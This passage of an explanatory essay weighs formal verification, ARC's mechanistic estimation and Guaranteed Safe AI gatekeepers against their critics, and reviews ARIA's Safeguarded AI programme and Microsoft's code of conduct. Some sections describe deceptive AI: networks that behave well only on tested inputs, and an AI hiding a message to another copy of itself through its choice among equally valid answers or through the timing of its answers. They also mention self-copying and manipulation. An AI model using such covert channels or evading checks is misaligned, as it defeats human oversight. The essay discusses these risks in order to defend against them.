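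But if the three conditions always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. Someone relying on the calculation needs good reason to believe that a search would have found such a connection.

ARC doesn't expect people to understand the explanations for large networks. An explanation might be as big as the network and just as incomprehensible. A program would use it to calculate the probability of a failure. If this worked, estimating a network's behaviour would require knowledge of its structure, but no person would need to have that knowledge.

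ARC wants the estimates to be "mechanistic", which loosely means that they come from the network's structure and don't assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a structural argument gives an estimate of 0 for a network's average output, but the network returns 1 on each of 100 random inputs. A statistician would estimate an average near 1. A mechanistic method would change its estimate only for those 100 inputs until there was a structural reason to expect 1 elsewhere. ARC wants this restriction because it is worried about networks that behave well on every input anyone tries and badly on others.

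In 2026, ARC had its first clear success with neural networks, though only with untrained ones. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a method for estimating the average output of a simple layered network from its weights, without running it. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method sometimes matched the accuracy of random sampling while using less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It could also sometimes estimate probabilities 100 times too small for sampling to measure, with an error below 30%. According to jamesrahenry's *predicting a network without running*, ARC then offered more than $150,000 in prizes for better methods.

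These networks had random weights, so they performed no task. Training connects units in ways the method doesn't track. ARC compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction. The next step would be to update the explanation each time training changes the weights, and ARC expects that step to be much harder.

In a 2026 overview, an ARC researcher acknowledges that the organisation has no clear definition of "mechanistic" and no non-trivial example in which it fully understands how to identify a network's structure and use it in an estimate. The researcher says that continued failure to find such an example would be a major warning sign.

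Obfuscation could also prevent us from understanding a network. Most cryptographers believe someone can scramble a program so thoroughly that reading it reveals nothing beyond what running it would. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, studying the finished network would reveal only its behavior. ARC therefore wants to record the network's structure as it develops during training.

The programme also rests on a conjecture that surprising behaviour always has a structural reason. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar (2025) proposes studying a formal version of the conjecture in wide random networks, because their outputs are nearly independent of one another. Dunbar describes the conjecture as a way to measure the limits of interpretability.

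Critics, including a former ARC researcher, object that some behaviour has no explanation inside the network. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the world, so anyone explaining the model has to accept this as a fact about the training data. But if they can also accept "the model behaves well when asked to" as such a fact, their explanation won't reveal the deception ARC is looking for. ARC hopes that a suitable measure of explanations will distinguish the two cases, but it doesn't yet have one.

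### How much of a network people can read

People could more easily write proofs like those of Gross and colleagues if they themselves understood large networks. Two of the best-known research teams have moved away from trying to understand such networks completely. Smith (2025) reports in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team has turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate problems.

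*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic. The team had long aimed to explain networks fully by breaking them into understandable parts, but this has proven difficult. The team now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring a model's internal activity. Lindsey attributes the change partly to the urgency of current safety problems, so it is only weak evidence that a full explanation is unattainable.

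In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire argued that networks are much easier to read than most researchers had thought. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives the example of a unit that responds to both foxes' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata thinks it detects pointed objects, whereas researchers had thought it showed that networks mix unrelated concepts. In a random sample of 500 units from GPT-2 XL, an older language model, he found that about 70% had one main meaning. For a newer model, Qwen3-32B, the figure was roughly 90%, counting each unit's positive and negative signals separately. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi considers the work important but warns against treating the new figures as a jump from the 1.7% that Cammarata had managed to interpret in 2023, because they aren't directly comparable.

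Even 90% may not be enough for a proof. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 units, so if the sample is representative, about 92,000 of them lack a single main meaning, and a proof would have to assume the worst about any whose effects it couldn't bound. Knowing what each unit responds to also doesn't determine what the units do together. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind points out that a unit for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when active alongside a unit for socks. Cammarata's findings could help researchers decide what to try to prove, but they would still have to account for how units interact.

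### What would settle the question

The most useful evidence on whether proofs require understanding would be a strong guarantee about the overall behaviour of a large network trained on ordinary text or images. The guarantee would have to stay strong as researchers added layers, because ARC expects worst-case errors to make such guarantees useless in deeper networks. If a verifier produced one by search alone, that would show that understanding the network isn't necessary even at that scale. If only proofs based on an explanation of the network succeeded, the pattern that Gross and colleagues found in a toy model would extend to realistic ones.

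Heuristic explanations need a different test. Researchers could train a network to fail on inputs so rare that random sampling would almost never find them, and keep the failure secret from a second team. If the second team could estimate the probability of failure from the weights and a record of training, and do so for many different hidden failures, ARC's approach would have worked on the kind of problem it was designed for. The approach could then give people good reason to trust an estimate, though it wouldn't provide a proof.

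It would be harder to show that verification is hopeless. Some specially constructed networks are known to be extremely hard to verify, but people only need proofs about the networks they actually train. For those networks, someone would have to show that ordinary training regularly produces important behaviour with no manageable proof, and that engineers can't avoid this by training networks to be easier to verify.

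## Can the safety of general-purpose AI be specified?

A proof about the overall behaviour of a modern language model may be out of reach for a long time, but some researchers think people don't need one. They would treat the network as untrusted and require a proof about each action it proposes. Goldhaber and Omohundro's *Provably Safe AI* dates the strategy to September 2023, when Omohundro, a computer scientist, and the physicist Max Tegmark proposed it.

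Tegmark and Omohundro made the most ambitious version of the claim. They argued that anyone who wants to be sure a powerful AI never lies, escapes or invents a bioweapon must impose those requirements formally and refuse to run any version that doesn't provably obey them. They imagined terrorists using AI to design a deadly virus, hiring a laboratory to make it and spreading it with drones. Their proposal would stop the plot at every stage by requiring proofs of safety. The AI would have to prove that its design was safe for humans, and neither the DNA synthesis machine nor the drones would operate without safety proofs of their own.

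In 2024 a larger group described a wider family of approaches. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, would give every such system three parts:

- **World model:** a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings.
- **Safety specification:** a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- **Verifier:** a program that checks whether the AI meets the specification according to the world model, and supplies a certificate that others can check.

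The group included Seshia, Szegedy and Clark Barrett, who helped develop Reluplex. They argue that testing alone can't justify enough confidence in powerful AI. They note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safety precautions within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better engineering theory has since cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. That is a good argument for modelling, but bridge designers rely on calculations, inspections and generous safety margins without proving that a bridge will stand.

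### Checking one proposed action

Suppose an AI manages part of an electricity grid and proposes sending an extra 12 megawatts through a transformer for the next hour. The safety specification requires the oil that cools the transformer to stay below 100 °C. The world model, with invented numbers, contains three facts:

- The oil is now between 68 and 72 °C.
- Each extra megawatt warms it by 1 to 1.5 °C over the hour.
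- The weather adds between 0 and 8 °C.

Using the worst-case value from each range, the verifier calculates 72 + 12 × 1.5 + 8 = 98 °C. This is below the limit, so a gatekeeper, the program between the AI and the grid, allows the action. If the AI proposes 15 megawatts instead, the worst case is 102.5 °C and the gatekeeper blocks it, even though the midpoints of the ranges give only about 93 °C. The verifier's calculation doesn't depend on how the AI chose either number.

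If the real values always lie within the ranges, the model is a sound over-approximation and the oil will stay below 100 °C. But if this transformer is old and warms by 1.8 °C per megawatt, the 12 megawatts that the gatekeeper approved could heat the oil to 101.6 °C. The certificate's reasoning would still be correct, but the model's ranges would not cover this transformer.

Dalrymple and colleagues would accept a proven upper limit on the probability of breaking the specification instead of an absolute guarantee, or in harder cases an estimate that approaches such a limit with more computation. However, they want the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification. An engineer could plausibly list those effects for the transformer, but nobody could list them for an AI that advises a president.

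### Symbols, molecules and skateboards

The main objection to Guaranteed Safe AI is that proofs are about symbols. Andrew Dickson argues that no system of rules describes physics, chemistry or biology completely enough for a proof to hold in the real world. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) quotes his example of the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Engineers proved that its onboard software would run as designed, but they proved nothing about the landing itself, and a defective transistor could still have made the software fail.

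Dickson thinks the harms that people fear most are the hardest to model. To predict exactly how a new virus would affect someone, he says, researchers would need detailed measurements of the person's whole body, and would then have to simulate several years of its interaction with the virus. One of the most advanced simulations of 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. He adds that if it were remotely practical to prove that a drone can't hurt anyone, such proofs should already exist, because they would be worth a great deal of money even if nobody worried about AI.

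Hatfield-Dodds makes a shorter version of the objection in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He argues that a world model, a specification and a verifier only replace the problem with that of showing that the world model matches the world. He would rather spend the time listing possible threats and asking directly why each would or wouldn't be a problem. He says the proposal that DNA synthesis machines should prove their products safe for humans would require a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

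Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher at Oregon State University, holds that safety in an open world can't be proved. A proof would require the system to measure its own ignorance perfectly, which he considers impossible. Suppose a self-driving car's world model gives a range of speeds for pedestrians, cyclists and other cars, and then a company starts selling a much faster electric skateboard. The old ranges are now wrong, but no calculation within the model would reveal this.

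Dietterich (2025), in *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, instead proposes treating safety as something that engineers, managers and regulators have to maintain for as long as a system is in use, a view he takes from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. They watch for anomalies and near misses, and guard against budget cuts and staff losses, which tend to make systems more dangerous. He still finds a use for verifiers because people can recognise bad behaviour in a learned component even without an explicit specification of correctness. For example, its output might jump erratically between two neighbouring training examples. A verifier could search for the worst jump, and engineers could then collect new data there.

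### Ammann's replies

Nora Ammann, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, agrees that its guarantees are about a model, but she argues that a model can be vague and still be true. A model that puts a temperature below 50 degrees is accurate whether the real temperature is 20 or 45, and a proof may need nothing more exact. This also answers much of Dickson's complaint about starting measurements, since the grid's verifier needed only a range for the oil temperature, 68 to 72 °C.

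The difficulty is making the ranges wide enough to be true but narrow enough to be useful. With warming of up to 1.5 °C per megawatt, the gatekeeper can allow about 13 extra megawatts. If the engineers raise the upper limit to 1.8 °C to cover old transformers, it can allow 11. If they know so little that they must assume 5 °C, it can allow only 4, and the grid's owner may well switch the gatekeeper off.

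Ammann gives the example of a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The soft rubber on the bat was the hardest part to model, but three extra virtual springs imitated it well enough for the robot to beat most people. She acknowledges that nobody had certified how far the springs could differ from real rubber. The example therefore shows that a crude model can be useful, which few critics deny, but not whether anyone can make a sound one.

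She answers the objection that nobody can formalise human values by saying that her approach mostly doesn't require it. People can instead specify which states the system must never enter, and separately what they want it to achieve. For example, "the oil must stay below 100 °C" doesn't mention human values. This works when harm shows up as something engineers can measure. "Never lies" doesn't meet that condition, because whether a sentence is a lie depends on what is true and what the speaker believes, and no sensor measures either.

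Ammann also argues that the verifier often doesn't have to prove that an action is safe in the long run. If there is a backup controller, as in Sha's Simplex architecture, the verifier needs to look only a couple of steps ahead and prove that the backup could still recover. Suppose that after someone cuts the load on the transformer, its oil never rises by more than another 3 °C. The AI's next few actions then have to keep the oil below 97 °C, so that the backup can still keep it within its limit. This answers Dickson's complaint that guarantees would cover only short periods well, but it needs a backup that can undo the damage, and there isn't one for a virus that has already spread or a published secret.

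Her most general reply is that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and she at least writes hers down. Other people can then criticise them, and a monitor can compare them with what happens. This makes mistakes easier to find, though the assumptions may still be false. If the oil warms faster than the model allows, the monitor can hand control to the backup. Dietterich's skateboard is a harder case, because the monitor has to detect that the skateboard matters.

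Two of the objections are less important than they look. Hatfield-Dodds says that the weights of large networks are intractable to reason about, and Ammann largely agrees, but her guarantees don't concern those weights. Dickson asks how anyone could know that the machine in front of them is the one described in the proof. Ammann would use tamper-resistant hardware and cryptography that ties each certificate to a particular system. The engineering is difficult, but verified bank cards pose the same problem.

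### An AI that can send only one bit

An AI might hide a message in an answer that passes every check. For example, if 1,024 different factory timetables are equally good, an AI asked to draw one up could send a 10-bit message (2¹⁰ = 1,024) to an accomplice or to another copy of itself through its choice of timetable.

Ammann would therefore require two proofs, one that the answer is correct and one that it is the only correct answer. The AI could then choose only whether to answer, which is one bit of information. For the timetable, the specification could include a tie-breaking rule, such as choosing the correct timetable that comes first alphabetically. Where uniqueness is too hard to prove, she would limit how much information the AI's choice of answer can carry.

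This ingeniously avoids the need for a specification that nobody can write. A commenter on her essay asked how anyone could build a sound over-approximation of human psychology to prove that an AI won't manipulate people. Another suggested that the one-bit rule already contains one, namely that nobody can manipulate a person with fewer than some number N of bits. But nobody knows N, and the same commenter pointed out that an AI might also send information through the timing of its answers. The rule also excludes ordinary conversation, since a page of prose carries thousands of bits and almost never has a unique correct wording.

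### A virus that can't open a human cell

Ammann's most detailed example takes on Dickson's hardest case. She agrees that nobody can calculate exactly how many times a particular person will cough after catching a particular virus. But a virus has to get into human cells before it can infect anyone, so she would check only whether it can:

1. List every protein that the virus's genes encode.
2. List every protein on the outer membrane of human cells.
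3. For each pair, model a patch of membrane with a radius of 100 nanometres, and work out whether the viral protein could help the virus enter the cell.
4. If any pair might allow entry, block the sequence.

With roughly 10 viral proteins and 3,000 membrane proteins, there would be about 30,000 pairs. Modeling them would be a lot of work, but far less than simulating 36 trillion cells for several years.

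The test is conservative, because many things that enter cells are harmless or useful. Many gene therapies, for example, use a modified virus to carry a working gene into a patient's cells, and Ammann says her test would rule out some helpful ones. She would therefore add a second stage. For each protein that could open a cell, researchers would look for an antibody that neutralises it and store its recipe. DNA machines would refuse only the sequences for which no antibody exists, and laboratories would scan the environment for the other sequences. She says all of this is too hard for now and presents it as an illustration.

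The example does answer Dickson's claim that only a simulation of the whole body would do. It replaces "harmless", which nobody can define, with "unable to enter a human cell", which biologists can at least state precisely. But a virus that kills wheat would pass this test, and so would one that can't infect people today but could after a few mutations. Two viral proteins might also open a cell together when neither could alone, and checking pairs would miss this. People could add each of these cases to the specification once they thought of it. Even then, to clear a sequence, the verifier would have to prove that none of the interactions can happen, and an approximate model of protein chemistry that is usually right wouldn't be enough.

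Omohundro answers Hatfield-Dodds differently in a comment on Ammann's essay. Under his proposal, a biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted DNA sequences, and the proof would establish only that nobody can make the machine produce any others. He says that he and Tegmark never meant a machine to work out which DNA is safe. Restricting the machine to a list is far easier to specify, since a short program can check whether a sequence is on it. But the proof would guarantee much less than in the 2023 scenario, where an AI had to prove its designs safe for humans. The board would have to judge safety by the usual methods, and a researcher with a new sequence would have to wait for its decision.

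### How much of general-purpose AI this covers

Ammann doesn't think her approach is promising for chatbots, because natural language is so open-ended that formally specifying safety seems intractable. It also doesn't suit problems that depend on what particular individuals will do. It suits fields with solid science and no chaotic behaviour, such as electricity grids and supply chains.

One commenter, who had researched generating programs from specifications, asked what fraction of economically valuable work could meet Ammann's conditions. Nobody in the discussion gave a figure, and the answer depends heavily on what one counts. Very few of the questions people ask a chatbot have a unique, provably correct answer. Software is more promising, since people can specify parts of it and AI now writes much of it. The share may be larger still for the equipment through which an AI could do the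 most damage, such as power stations, water supplies and DNA machines. Ammann also expects that many narrow applications could add up to something fairly general, because the same tools would help build each one.

She also has in mind AI systems capable enough that talking to them directly may be unsafe, since they might manipulate people or copy themselves elsewhere, but not capable enough to discover new laws of physics. People would keep such a system contained and take only checked answers from it. So even if everything worked, her proposal would make a general-purpose AI safe by limiting what people use it for. That may be a sensible trade-off for the most dangerous systems, but it doesn't specify safety for general-purpose AI.

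In his reply to Ammann, Hatfield-Dodds complains that supporters cite well-understood, closed domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but cite the dangers of near-future AI to argue that it is important. He calls the approach "vaporware" and thinks it is laughable to claim that people can build sound approximations that are useful. He likes the idea of monitoring a system while it runs, but says this would be pointless if anyone really believed they had a guarantee.

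His last point is slightly unfair, because the guarantee holds only if the world model is right, and the monitor checks the world model. But "guaranteed safe" suggests something stronger than "safe if these assumptions hold", and one commenter who works on the approach considers the name a misnomer. The complaint about feasibility and importance is harder to answer. The grid example is feasible, but most people worry about the virus example, which isn't feasible yet.

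Omohundro responds that critics have misunderstood his argument, which is that a complex system without a proof of safety is very likely to be unsafe, not that proofs make safety easy. He also claims that powerful AI will find and exploit any weaknesses in such a system. He may be right, but that would show only that people need these proofs, not that they can get them.

### What ARIA's programme has found so far

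The largest practical test has been Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme from Britain's publicly funded Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), initially led by David Dalrymple. When it began in 2024, it aimed to build a gatekeeper and show that frontier AI could do useful work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan from May 2026, that success was also meant to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through such gatekeepers.

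The programme has since changed course more than once. In November 2025 it cancelled an £18 million award for machine learning research. Dalrymple says in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that AI had progressed faster than he expected, and that ordinary frontier models would soon have many of the abilities the money was meant to develop. ARIA put the money instead into tools for writing models, specifications and proofs.

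It then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and moved its applications work to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that the original plan assumed companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, and that this assumption proved wrong. Showing that AI is safer behind a gatekeeper than in a chat window is less useful when anyone can already use it in a chat window. Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple as director, also thinks international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely to come in time. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with secure software.

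Dalrymple had also become more pessimistic about timing. Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’* reports that he said in January 2026 that the science needed to make advanced AI reliable probably won't arrive in time, given the economic pressure. He thought the next best option was to control and mitigate the downsides.

These changes happened because of faster AI progress and politics, not because a proof failed, and the plan still lists grids and medical devices as later applications. But ARIA gave up the round of projects that would have come closest to answering Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds, who both already accept that verification works for software. One first-round project that ARIA highlights concerns the supply of medicines. The team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of its processes, and is now working with companies to test applications. This is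 useful groundwork but not yet a gatekeeper with a record of safe operation. ARIA's *Funded projects* shows that several of the theory projects had finished by September 2026 while others continued, and that cybersecurity funding was still available. The programme ends in 2027.

Work on verified software has produced more results. Ammann points to HACMS, an earlier American military programme whose verified components, including the seL4 system, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real machines, one of them a helicopter with people on board. Dalrymple's preferred demonstration was a verified firewall for the internet connections that power grids and air traffic control now use. Tegmark has also moved towards verified software. *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) proposes having a powerful network write verified programs, which people would then use instead of the network. In his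 tests, AI produced a program with a valid proof for 82% of tasks in one verification language, Dafny, but only 27% in Lean. Those figures are a year old, and more recent Lean proofs by AI suggest they understate what is now possible.

In the discussion of Ammann's essay, one person objected that better software security is not really an AI safety plan. Another replied that a carefully controlled AI is little use if somebody can steal a copy and remove the controls. Both are right, since secure software would make containment much more realistic but wouldn't determine what a contained AI should be allowed to do.

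### Rules in ordinary English

Companies that sell chatbots have mostly taken the opposite approach and written down what they want in ordinary language. A recent example is Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a 37-page draft from September 2026. Microsoft had not yet trained any models on it and planned to publish a revised version in late 2026 to guide development from 2027.

The draft covers much that no one has tried to specify formally. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026), the draft forbids models from helping with weapons of mass destruction, mass surveillance or large-scale manipulation, whatever a customer asks for. It also requires them to weigh the likelihood and severity of harm against the harm of refusing a reasonable request. Models must accept correction and shutdown and, according to Digital Trends'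 *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else*, should fail a task rather than break a rule to finish it.

Nobody can prove that a model obeys Microsoft's new code of conduct, because the code's central terms have no exact definitions. Microsoft is aware of the problem. According to ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*, the company asked the public "Where is the language too loose to evaluate?" and what "human flourishing" means in concrete terms.

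Microsoft plans to measure compliance by testing. InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026) describes an initial set of 15 behaviours, each of which the company breaks down into smaller traits it can score. The sample conversations came from one of Microsoft's own models. The company admits that many of the behaviours can conflict and that nobody has settled how to measure human wellbeing. A high score would be evidence about conversations like those in the test, subject to the limits that Goodfellow and Papernot described for all testing.

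Some of the rules could become formal specifications, however. One of Microsoft's scenarios tests whether a model that is transferring files stops when told to, without undoing the work already done. Let "stopped" be true from the moment the user says stop until the user's next instruction. The rule is then:

**G [ stopped ⇒ no file changes ]**

A small program between the model and the file system could enforce this, and engineers could prove that it does so whatever the model tries. They could handle shutdown and access limits in much the same way. But another scenario tests whether a model is open about being artificial when a lonely user wants an emotional bond. A program could add "I am an AI" to every reply, but the model could still encourage the user to forget it.

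Ammann regards explicit, auditable specifications as an advantage over training a model on a written constitution, where it is unclear how the text affects behaviour. She is right that this effect is unclear, but specifications have less of an advantage in auditing, because far more people can read and object to 37 pages of English than a world model in a formal language. A company could use both, with proofs for the rules about files, access and shutdown, and training and tests for everything else, including most of what people worry about in a chatbot.

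### What would change minds

A verified firewall that nobody can break into would be valuable, but it shouldn't persuade the critics much, because they doubt world models, not proofs about software. A gatekeeper on a working electricity grid would be better evidence. Engineers could publish the world model in advance and let an AI make suggestions for a year while people ran the grid as usual. The engineers would then count how often real measurements fell outside the model's ranges and how many good suggestions the gatekeeper refused. If both numbers were very low, Hatfield-Dodds would have to give up his claim that useful sound approximations are unrealistic. If engineers could reduce one number only by increasing the other, Ammann's supporters should lose confidence, since they chose grids as a favourable case.

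Dietterich would reasonably want a test that includes faults and equipment the monitor's designers had never heard of. An independent team could introduce these and measure how often the monitor detected them before any damage was done. Good results would make his claim that safety in an open world can't be proved matter less in practice, but they wouldn't refute it. For harmful DNA, a first step would be a cell-entry test that flags every known human virus, including some its designers had not seen, but passes most harmless sequences.

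Goldhaber and Omohundro's list of projects includes a much smaller test, a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. Hatfield-Dodds called this a great proposal and offered to bet up to $10,000 that nobody would attempt it or that the attempt would fail. A supporter of the approach broadly accepted terms under which Hatfield-Dodds wins if nobody has verified such a design and made at least three copies by the end of 2026. If somebody has, experts have until the end of 2027 to try to open one. A lock is simple and involves no human psychology or biology, so failure would be a bad sign for anything more complicated. But when someone suggested first defining what counts as picking a lock, another participant replied that finding a definition without loopholes was a large part of the challenge. They agreed to leave disputes to a human arbiter.
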